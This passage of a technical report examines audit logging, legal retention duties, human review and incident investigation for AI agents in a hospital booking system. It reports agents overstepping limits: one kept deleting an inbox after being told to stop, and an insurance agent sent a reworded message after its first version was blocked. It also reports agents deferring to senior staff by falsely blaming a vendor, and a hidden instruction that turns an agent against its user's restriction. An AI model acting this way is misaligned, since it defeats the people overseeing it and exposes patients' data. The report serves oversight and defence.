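Suppose the insurer's auditor wants to check that a clerk approved each message before an agent sent it. The auditor needs the times, the message number and the approver, but not the patient's name or the contents. The hospital can prepare for this by hashing every field separately with its own secret random value:

cⱼ = H(rⱼ ‖ nameⱼ ‖ valueⱼ)

The log entry contains these codes. For each field that the auditor may see, the hospital reveals the value and rⱼ, and the auditor recomputes the code. The other fields stay hidden, and the hospital can't substitute a false value for any field it reveals. When an auditor needs to read a message in full, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting it so that only that auditor can open it.

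The hospital could still choose to show only the entries that make it look good. To prevent this, the auditor should pick entries at random after the hospital has published the root of the tree. If 1% of the messages broke a rule, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The auditor would read 300 messages instead of the tens of thousands the hospital might send in a month.

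A zero-knowledge proof can reduce the exposure further by letting the hospital prove to an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The hospital could prove, for example, that every message in the log for March has a valid approval, or that every structured request contains only the three permitted fields. The AEPD mentions the idea in an example about checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Asking the organiser would avoid downloading the whole list, and a zero-knowledge method might avoid exposing anyone's data.

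Such a proof covers only what is in the log, so it can't reveal a message that the harness left out. It is also difficult to prove things about free text. The hospital could try to prove that a classifier found no diagnosis in a message, but the classifier might have missed a reworded diagnosis. Proving that a large model ran correctly also takes far more computing than running it.

Another approach is to use secure hardware, which runs a program in an isolated part of a processor and signs a statement about which program ran, a process called attestation. The auditor could supply a program that reads the decrypted messages inside the hardware and outputs only the number of violations. Attestation can also tie a log entry to the software that produced it. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware. The attestation will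 also still be valid if the program has a bug or a message never reaches it.

### What the law requires

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and restricts how long an organisation may keep it in identifiable form, but it also requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 32 requires security measures that match the risk, such as encryption and pseudonymisation. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data, but makes exceptions for data the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. A patient can also ask the hospital to keep data it would otherwise delete if she needs it for a legal claim of her own.

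Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must support automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, metadata and references may be enough if they serve the same purposes.

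Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to change this requirement. Six months is therefore a default minimum, and it doesn't justify keeping every message indefinitely.

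These two duties start on the same dates as Article 12, in December 2027 or August 2028, according to the 2026 amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which could include some hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Booking a routine visit probably doesn't make a system high-risk, but Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

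The amending law also lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to retain data and documents that the Office needs to check compliance. This power applies only to certain systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying model. It does not cover a hospital that only uses such a system, but the hospital's vendor might have to keep logs that the hospital had asked it to delete.

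In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. A separate provision requires them to keep written policies, and records of any activity that the rule requires them to document, for six years. That period starts when the document was created or when it was last in effect, whichever is later. The provision doesn't explicitly require hospitals to keep every raw log entry for six years, although some may do so as a precaution.

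Data protection authorities began to address agents directly in 2026. The AEPD says organisations should design agents' memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights to access, correct and erase their data, and should set separate retention periods for different categories of data. If the patient's file wrongly stated that she had depression and is later corrected, the log should still show that the agent sent the false statement. The hospital can add a linked entry with the correction and leave the original unchanged until its deletion date.

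The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. One part, *Data protection and privacy risks*, says that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data and shouldn't give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. It also warns that dividing work among specialised agents may improve accuracy but make it harder to see what data the system uses and where it makes decisions. The ICO is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively. The report isn't formal guidance, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*.

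### A retention schedule for the hospital

No law sets a complete schedule for the booking system, so the hospital has to choose periods and justify them. One possible schedule would be:

| Record | Kept for | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-file contents that agents read | Not copied into the main log | The entry refers to the version of the file |
| Model traffic in the proxy's log | 30 days | Destroy the text and keys, but keep the results of the daily comparison |
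| Handoffs, messages to insurers, and what the clerk's screen displayed | 1 year | Destroy the keys and ciphertext |
| Metadata on routine actions, such as calendar searches | 6 months | Delete |
| Metadata on approvals, blocked actions, and access to or disclosure of patient data | 3 years | Delete, but keep the hashes that later proofs need |
| Records of who read the log and who deleted data | 3 years | Delete |
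| Policies and reports of log reviews | 6 years after they were last in effect | Delete |

Thirty days gives staff time to compare the proxy's log with the harness's and investigate any differences. If the system were high-risk, the hospital might have to keep this traffic for six months, unless data protection law required earlier deletion. The three-year period should match the local deadline for legal claims. The six-year period follows HIPAA, so a European hospital would need its own reason to use it.

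Suppose job 208 ran on 12 January and the patient learned of the disclosure the next day. If she complained that week, every record in the table would still be available. The compliance office would place a hold on the job to stop the automatic deletion of its records and keys. The hold would also have to cover the version of her file that the agents read.

If she complained in June instead, the proxy's text would be gone. The hospital could still use the handoff and the message to the insurer to prove that both contained the diagnosis. But it could no longer see everything in the insurance agent's context, so it would be harder to explain why the agent included the diagnosis.

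By the following March, only the metadata would remain. It would show that the agent sent free text to the insurer and that the clerk approved the message without opening the attachment, but not that the text mentioned depression. If the insurer produced its own copy, the hospital couldn't check it against the hash in the chain without the destroyed key. A hospital that often receives late complaints might therefore keep messages to insurers for longer than a year and delete handoffs sooner, since only the messages left the hospital.

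## Human review of consequential actions

In job 208, the enforcement point held the reworded message to the insurer, but the clerk approved it without opening the attachment, and the diagnosis reached the insurer. Human review prevents harm only if the right actions go to someone who can tell what they will do and has time to think about them.

### Forms of review

Approval before an action gives a person the most control over a single step. Some systems also let the reviewer edit an action that the enforcement point escalates, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). With such a system, the clerk could have removed the attachment and sent the rest.

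When a person approves a plan, they review the intended steps once, before the agents start. This takes less time, but the plan may leave out the detail that matters. A plan for job 208 might have read "look up the details, confirm cover, book the visit, text the patient", and a careful reviewer would have approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a programming agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The enforcement point should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and hold any action that departs from it.

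In live supervision, a person watches the agents work and can stop them. The stop control has to work outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. The hospital's stop button should revoke the agents' tokens, so that the enforcement point refuses every further call whatever the model does. Even then, a person can't interrupt a message that takes a second to send, so supervision is most useful for long series of similar actions.

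Reviewing a random sample of past actions can't prevent a disclosure, but it can reveal a mistake that agents keep making. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers check 200 random actions a day. They have an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful action on a given day, and a 99.8% chance over 30 days. A random sample also includes actions that no filter flagged, so the hospital can learn what its filters miss.

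Two-person approval is for the few actions where one person's mistake would do too much harm. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it, the rate stays close to 20%. The system should show each reviewer the request separately and reveal their decisions only after both have decided.

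### Choosing a form of review

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage they could do. For sensitive data, it helps to divide damage into sensitivity and scale, meaning the number of people affected. The hospital could then use this rule:

1. If the policy forbids an action, block it without asking anyone.
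2. If staff can fully undo the action and it discloses nothing restricted, let it run and check a sample.
3. If staff can't undo it, but software can verify that it involves only permitted facts, let it run and check a larger sample.
4. If staff can't undo it and it involves restricted data or text that software can't classify, have a person approve it first.
5. If it affects many people, have a person approve the plan and supervise with a stop control. If it is also irreversible and sensitive, have two people approve it.

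| Action | Reversible | Sensitivity | Scale | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read psychiatric notes for a clerk | No | High | One patient | Blocked |
| Book a visit | Yes | Low | One patient | Sample |
| Read the policy number and visit type | No | Moderate | One patient | Larger sample |
| Send the insurer the three permitted facts | No | Moderate | One patient | Larger sample |
| Send the insurer free text or an attachment | No | Possibly high | One patient | Approval first |
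| Move 400 visits because a surgeon is ill | Mostly | Low | Many patients | Approved plan and stop control |
| Send 400 patients' records to a new insurer | No | High | Many patients | Two people |

This would replace the hospital's policy of having a clerk approve every message to an insurer. At 1,000 bookings a day and two minutes a message, that policy takes 33 hours of work a day. Most of the messages contain only the three permitted facts, and software can confirm that more reliably than a clerk reviewing her hundredth message. The system has to measure scale across actions, as with the payment cap in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, an agent could send 400 records one at a time without triggering the fifth step.

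Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. The hospital could handle calendar changes this way, but a message to the insurer can't be undone once it is sent, so it needs a check beforehand. Reading sensitive data can't be undone either, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

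### What a reviewer needs to see

The question "coverage request, approve?" gave the clerk almost nothing to judge. A better screen for job 208 would contain the following:

| Information | Job 208 |
|---|---|
| Effect | Sends a message and an attachment outside the hospital. Nobody can recall them. |
| Data and recipient | Policy number, visit type, date, and free text built from restricted notes. Goes to the insurer's coverage service. |
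| Authority | Clerk 114's request to confirm cover. Rule 3 permits only the three facts. |
| Earlier steps | The enforcement point blocked a previous version. |
| Alternatives | Send only the three facts, reject, or pass to the privacy officer. |

The clerk's job doesn't give her access to psychiatric notes, so showing her the full attachment would disclose the diagnosis to another person. The screen can show that the text comes from restricted notes and include an option to send the message without it. If someone has to read the text, the request should go to a reviewer who is allowed to read it.

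*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the restriction.

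Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

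People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long. It is less certain whether the way the information was arranged also helped. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The hospital case was of this difficult kind, because the diagnosis passed through several agents. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, a far higher share than a real reviewer would see.

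The facts shown to a reviewer should come from the software that records the agents' actions, because an agent's own summary may leave out the problem. Hossain and colleagues' recorder tracks which files an agent used to make each new file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer, however careful, would have had no warning about the rest. Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the exact action shown, so an agent that later changes the recipient or the attachment has to request approval again.

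### How many requests people can review

At 1,000 bookings a day with ten actions each, the hospital's agents take 10,000 actions. Suppose 10 of these are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Its daily queue is:

0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 9 + 200 = 209 requests

One person spending two minutes on each request needs about seven hours to review the queue. The queue contains nine of the ten harmful actions, mixed in with 200 harmless requests, and the tenth never reaches the reviewer.

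Attention may fall as the day goes on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful action at request number ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle with full attention. If C is 50, the reviewer stops every harmful action up to the 50th request, half of them at the 75th, and one in five from the 90th onwards. The table applies this to the hospital, assuming harmful requests arrive evenly through the day and each reviewer starts fresh in the morning.

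| Filter | Requests a day | Reviewers | Hours each | Harmful requests in the queue | Harms stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 209 | 1 | 7.0 | 9 | 4.2 |
| The same | 209 | 2 | 3.5 | 9 | 6.6 |
| The same | 209 | 4 | 1.7 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 58 | 1 | 1.9 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 |

With a single reviewer, the filter that catches 80% prevents almost twice as many harms as the one that catches 90%, because it leaves the reviewer enough attention for the requests that matter. A filter that catches only 50% frees more attention but misses so much that it prevents fewer harms than the 80% filter.

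Turan found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by programming agents, about two-thirds of them risky enough to need approval or blocking. With C at 50, the best setting sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the risky ones through, compared with 39% when every action went to review. With C at 10, the best setting let 56% of the risky actions through, compared with 69% when every action went to review. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed formula. The simulation therefore shows what fatigue would do if it followed that formula, but the hospital can't use it to find its own clerks' limit.

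The study also raises doubts about what counts as a mistake. Three language-model personas labelled the 125 actions and agreed only moderately. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, the cautious one only 45. People might agree more or less than the personas did, but a hospital that leaves "risky" undefined will get different decisions from different clerks.

An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C at 25, a filter that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after only 50 filler actions. A filter that escalated 26% resisted the attack until about 100. The hospital could limit how many requests one job can add to the queue, and pause the agents if requests suddenly surge.

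### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that the system is probably right, can affect even the first review of the day.

The best figures come from Anthropic, which develops programming agents. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may give plans more thought, but they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way of doing the work.

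A careful reviewer can still have a high approval rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 200 of the 209 requests in the hospital's queue, or 96%. OpenAI reports that an automated reviewer for its programming agent, which can't get bored, approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it in internal use. Checking whether reviewers are paying attention requires knowing which requests they should have rejected.

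Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the hospital's clerk rejected 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, she would stop fewer than one of the nine in her queue. She might do better, because the testers were working on projects that weren't theirs and most of the requests they saw were routine, while hers would have passed a filter first. But the result still casts doubt on the assumption in Turan's formula that a fresh reviewer catches everything, because most of the failures in Anthropic's test happened before fatigue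 could explain them.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents to VentureBeat's October 2026 survey said they let agents push changes to live systems without human review.

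Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. Some reports had both problems.

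One such request was to approve `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Another user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users permanently lost some or all of their files in 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether the files could be recovered. People rarely publish a report when they catch a mistake in time, so the collection can't show how often review works. It does show that failures involve uninformative requests as well as too many requests.

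Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing also weakens the reviewer over time. People who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice doing it themselves, and so become worse at noticing its mistakes. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests that discourage scrutiny.

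Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Their position paper draws largely on research about other kinds of automation and about chatbots. It gives the hospital good reason to check its reviewers' skills, but does not estimate how quickly those skills might decline.

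### Rules that users write in advance

Rules could spare people from making the same decision repeatedly. Yan tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and arranging an airport trip. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

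One group of participants approved or rejected every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that overreached. A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote own rules |
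|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

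Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked only overreaching actions, but they couldn't know that in advance, and a firm rule is risky when the category is broad. The experiment doesn't explain why participants who wrote rules then approved more requests than the other groups. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but they rated their control no higher than the other groups did.

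The simulated day took only a few minutes and had no real consequences. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, which weakened the randomisation, although the initial randomised sample gave a similar result. For the hospital, the experiment suggests that "ask a clerk" is a poor default for cases that someone can settle beforehand. The compliance office can decide once that no booking request may include psychiatric data, so clerks don't have to make that decision at the end of a long shift.

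### Proposed remedies and their evidence

Some evidence supports reducing the number of requests. Testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer, which fits Turan's model. But in Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests blocked no more overreach than those who received 18. Both numbers may have been too small for fatigue to matter. Fewer requests would not prevent the mistakes people make when fresh, so the hospital should also improve the information in each request.

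*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting errors, known as canaries, among the real requests to see whether reviewers reject them. It also recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject requests. If reviewers approve requests only as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. The enforcement point must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it, and the audit record must mark it as a test without showing the reviewer the mark.

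Anthropic's study shows that planted errors can measure attention, but each person saw only one, so it can't show whether regular tests improve attention. Measurement also takes time. Even if the hospital plants two errors a day for 20 working days, a clerk who catches 36 of the 40 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 77% to 96%. Mitchell and colleagues, who also propose canaries, warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of a careful review. Managers could reduce both problems by using the results to schedule breaks and retraining, but not in performance reviews.

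Rotation moves people to other work before their attention fades. In the calculation above, four reviewers stop nine harms while one stops about four, but that gain comes entirely from Turan's assumed formula. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and enforced breaks but did not test either on people who review agents. Rotation could also help clerks keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work, if they sometimes make bookings themselves. The hospital could test rotation by comparing how many planted errors clerks catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

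Role separation means that the person who benefits from an action doesn't approve it. The clerk wants the booking finished, so she has a reason to approve the message without careful review. A privacy officer has no such reason, but knows less about the patient's visit and may approve the message just as readily because of that. Mitchell and colleagues argue sensibly for separation but again don't test it. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on agents.

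### Review by other agents

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether a person's status affects how agents review their claims. An agent had to find the cause of an incident and record it in an official report. The evidence pointed to an internal fault, but the person who reported the incident blamed an outside vendor. They ran ten models 480 times in total, 120 for each of four kinds of reporter.

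Agents falsely blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the reporter was an intern, and in 20.0% when the same claim came from a vice president with power over the reviewing agent. They also opened fewer of the available records when the claim came from the vice president. Six of the ten models falsely blamed the vendor at least once in that condition. Rates ranged from zero for the two GPT models to two-thirds for Grok 4.20, although each model had only 12 runs.

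A smaller test of 48 runs examined the reporter's title and power separately. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher when the reporter had power, but with so few runs this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The title alone did not raise the error rate. The researchers then added an independent check of the evidence before the report became official, and the false claim appeared in none of 20 new runs, again with a single model.

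At the hospital, a surgeon might tell the coordinator that the insurer needs the full history. An agent reviewing the message should get the relevant rule and the evidence, but not the surgeon's rank. If rank matters because surgeons have wider permissions, software can check those permissions and give the agent only the result. The same precaution makes sense for human reviewers, although this experiment didn't test them.

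An agent's arguments can also sway its reviewer. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Leaving out the tool text also keeps most hidden instructions from reaching the reviewer. In the tests described in Anthropic's earlier article, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission to take a drastic step.

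A later version blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the August study, while the human testers rejected 143. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

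Handoffs between agents need a separate check because a coordinator's instruction looks like a user's request to the receiving agent's reviewer. If the hospital's coordinator told the insurance agent to include background information, a reviewer that saw only the insurance agent's conversation would treat this as the clerk's request. Anthropic's reviewer checks the job when one agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still visible, and then checks the other agent's actions when the results come back.

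The hospital could combine the two kinds of reviewer. At the error rates from Anthropic's earlier tests, an automated reviewer would flag about 48 of the 10,000 daily actions, 8 of them harmful, and a person could check all 48 in under two hours. The rates at the hospital would probably differ because those tests involved programming, so the hospital should measure them on its own actions. The random sample would help show what the automated reviewer misses.

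### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

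- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

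Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules like these barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. Even if a vendor provides a clear screen and a stop button, reviewers might still approve most harmful requests. The Act doesn't specify how many mistakes an effective overseer should catch. Reviewers' results on planted errors would give a regulator stronger evidence than a policy document would.

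The duty to stop in a safe state also affects staffing. If the hospital used agents for emergency triage, which the Act treats as high-risk, stopping the agents would leave patients waiting for someone to assess them. Pressing the stop button would be safe only if enough nurses on shift could do triage themselves, and they would need regular practice without the agents.

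## Reconstructing an incident from the record

Job 208 ran on 12 January, and the patient learned the next day that her insurer knew about her depression. When she complains, the hospital appoints a small team to investigate. The team should not include anyone who built the booking system or approved the message. It has to find out which action disclosed the diagnosis, what caused it, which rules it broke, who else received the data, and who is accountable.

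### Preserving the evidence

The team first suspends deletion of all records about the patient, since it doesn't yet know which job to look at. The proxy's log of model traffic is the most urgent, because the hospital normally deletes it after 30 days. The team also asks the insurer to keep its copies and any record of who opened them.

The same fault may be exposing other patients' data. An administrator can revoke the agents' permission to send free text to insurers and leave the rest of the system running. Restarting the agents or clearing their shared notes would be a mistake, because either could destroy evidence.

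Before anyone interprets the log, software should check its hashes against the published ones and compare it with the second record, because people and models often overlook altered entries. Ma and colleagues' audit software also checks that a case file is complete, which means it contains every item the record refers to, all of the organisation's policies, the final outputs, and material from every stage of the work. The team needs all the policies because the agents may have violated a rule they never looked up.

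### Tracing the diagnosis backwards

The team uses the keyed hash of the patient's number to find every message sent to the insurer about her. Only one mentions depression. The insurance agent sent it at 10:44:15 on 12 January, and the insurer's signed receipt matches it. The insurer's files contain no earlier mention of the diagnosis, which rules out an old pharmacy bill as the source.

The team then asks at each step where the diagnosis came from. Suppose it finds the following:

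1. The diagnosis was already in the coordinator's handoff to the insurance agent.
2. The coordinator had copied it from the records agent's summary of the patient's file.
3. The coordinator had asked the records agent for "the patient's details" without specifying which ones.
4. The patient database had returned the whole file, because it checked only the records agent's own account and not the clerk's permissions.
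5. No agent in the job had read a shared note about the patient, and the scanned letters in her file contain no hidden instruction.

Another possible cause is the instruction in the coordinator's new version, 5.1, to include relevant background in every handoff. To test this, the team can rerun the job with mock services, 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. A single rerun would prove little because the output of hosted models varies from run to run. If the diagnosis reaches the insurance agent in 18 runs with the instruction and 3 without it, the instruction made the disclosure much more likely but wasn't necessary for it.

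### How an error enters at a handoff

In job 208 the same fact passed from agent to agent. The source of an error is harder to find when the information changes a little at each step, as it did in another of Ma and colleagues' simulated workplaces. A finance manager said in a meeting that he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer. Only a pricing committee could approve the discount, and nobody had asked the committee. One agent summarised the meeting. Others updated the customer database and the sales forecast and drafted an email, and a sales agent decided whether to send the email.

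In 38 of 150 runs (25%), the final email misstated whether the committee had approved the discount or received a request for it. Only 3 of 146 first summaries got the decision wrong, but 137 omitted the manager's caution that he was giving only his own inclination. The database entry then misstated the decision in 43 of 150 runs. Its status field offered four values, none of which meant "one manager is in favour and nobody has asked the committee", and its note field held only 200 characters.

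An investigator looking for the first false statement would often stop at the database entry and miss the summary before it, which was accurate about the decision but had lost the detail that the next agent needed. Later agents also made the error worse. In 50 runs, the database and a summary disagreed, and a later agent had to reconcile them. It chose the version closer to approval in 41 of those runs and never pointed out the contradiction.

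The wrong status appeared in 96 runs, but in 60 of them a later step caught it before it reached the customer, most often when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. The hospital should look for near misses as well as disclosures, because the same handoff may fail again and the error may not be caught.

Adding four fields for approval details to the database didn't help. The email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with them and 9 of 30 without them. The difference could be chance, but Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may treat a completed approval field as evidence that somebody did the check. A safer design would have software fill in the status from the committee's own record.

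### Testing each step against the rules

The team has to apply version 14 of the hospital's policy, which was in force on 12 January.

| Event | Under version 14 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinator asks for "the patient's details" | Complied, since no rule covers how agents word requests | Invited a broad answer |
| 2. Records agent opens the file | Complied, since this agent may open files | Brought the diagnosis into the job |
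| 3. Coordinator hands over the coverage request | Complied with rule 6, which doesn't limit the data in a handoff | Passed the diagnosis to the insurance agent |
| 4. Insurance agent tries to write to the insurer | Attempted to break rule 3 | None, because the enforcement point blocked it |
| 5. Clerk approves a reworded message | Complied, since the rule requires approval but not reading the attachment | Released the message |
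| 6. Insurance agent sends it | Broke rule 3, which allows only three facts | Disclosed the diagnosis |

Only the insurance agent broke a rule. If the team stopped there, the hospital might rewrite that agent's instructions and leave the causes in place. The first three events broke no rules only because the rules didn't limit what one agent could ask of another or pass on to it.

### Finding everyone else who received the data

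The team now follows the diagnosis forwards. It checks each agent that received the summary, everything those agents wrote afterwards, the shared notes, and any files they saved. It also asks the insurer which employees opened the message and whether the diagnosis entered another system, such as one that sets premiums.

Other patients may be affected. Searching for handoffs from version 5.1 that carry the "psychiatric" label would find some of them. But the reworded message in job 208 had no such label, so the team should also read every free-text message that went to an insurer after that version went live. If the rerun without the new instruction also leaked, the search has to include earlier versions.

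### Assigning responsibility

The insurance agent acted, but the errors that led to its action came from the coordinator and the records agent. Responsibility for the design lies with the people who let the records agent's account open whole files, approved the new instruction, wrote rule 6 without a limit on data, and gave the clerk an approval screen that hid what she was releasing, rather than with either agent. The clerk also played a part, but she wasn't allowed to read psychiatric notes, so she couldn't have checked the attachment properly.

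Du and Chen divide the question in the way that negligence law does. Their system, Audita, reports which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. To measure whether an action made a difference, they use a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before removing the action would prevent the outcome. In job 208, removing any one of the records agent's summary, the handoff, the approval or the final message would have prevented the disclosure, so k is 0 and each gets a degree of 1. If a shared note had also contained the diagnosis, and the insurance agent would have used either source, the disclosure would still have happened without the handoff. In that case k would be 1 for both the handoff and the note, and each would get a degree of ½. The degrees aren't shares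 of blame and needn't add up to 1.

Causation alone is a poor basis for blame, partly because an attacker can make an innocent agent a cause of harm. Du and Chen describe an insider that causes harm only when a chosen victim has sent a message, and cites that message as its reason. The victim's innocent message is then a real cause of the harm. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own conduct also breached a duty.

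At the hospital, this test would clear the coordinator because rule 6 imposed no duty to limit the data. That is fair to the coordinator, but the verdict depends heavily on how well the rules are written. Du and Chen intend the result to inform human and legal judgment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also lets software propose a cause, but when the result assigns responsibility within an organisation, it requires a named person to decide.

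### How well software finds the decisive error

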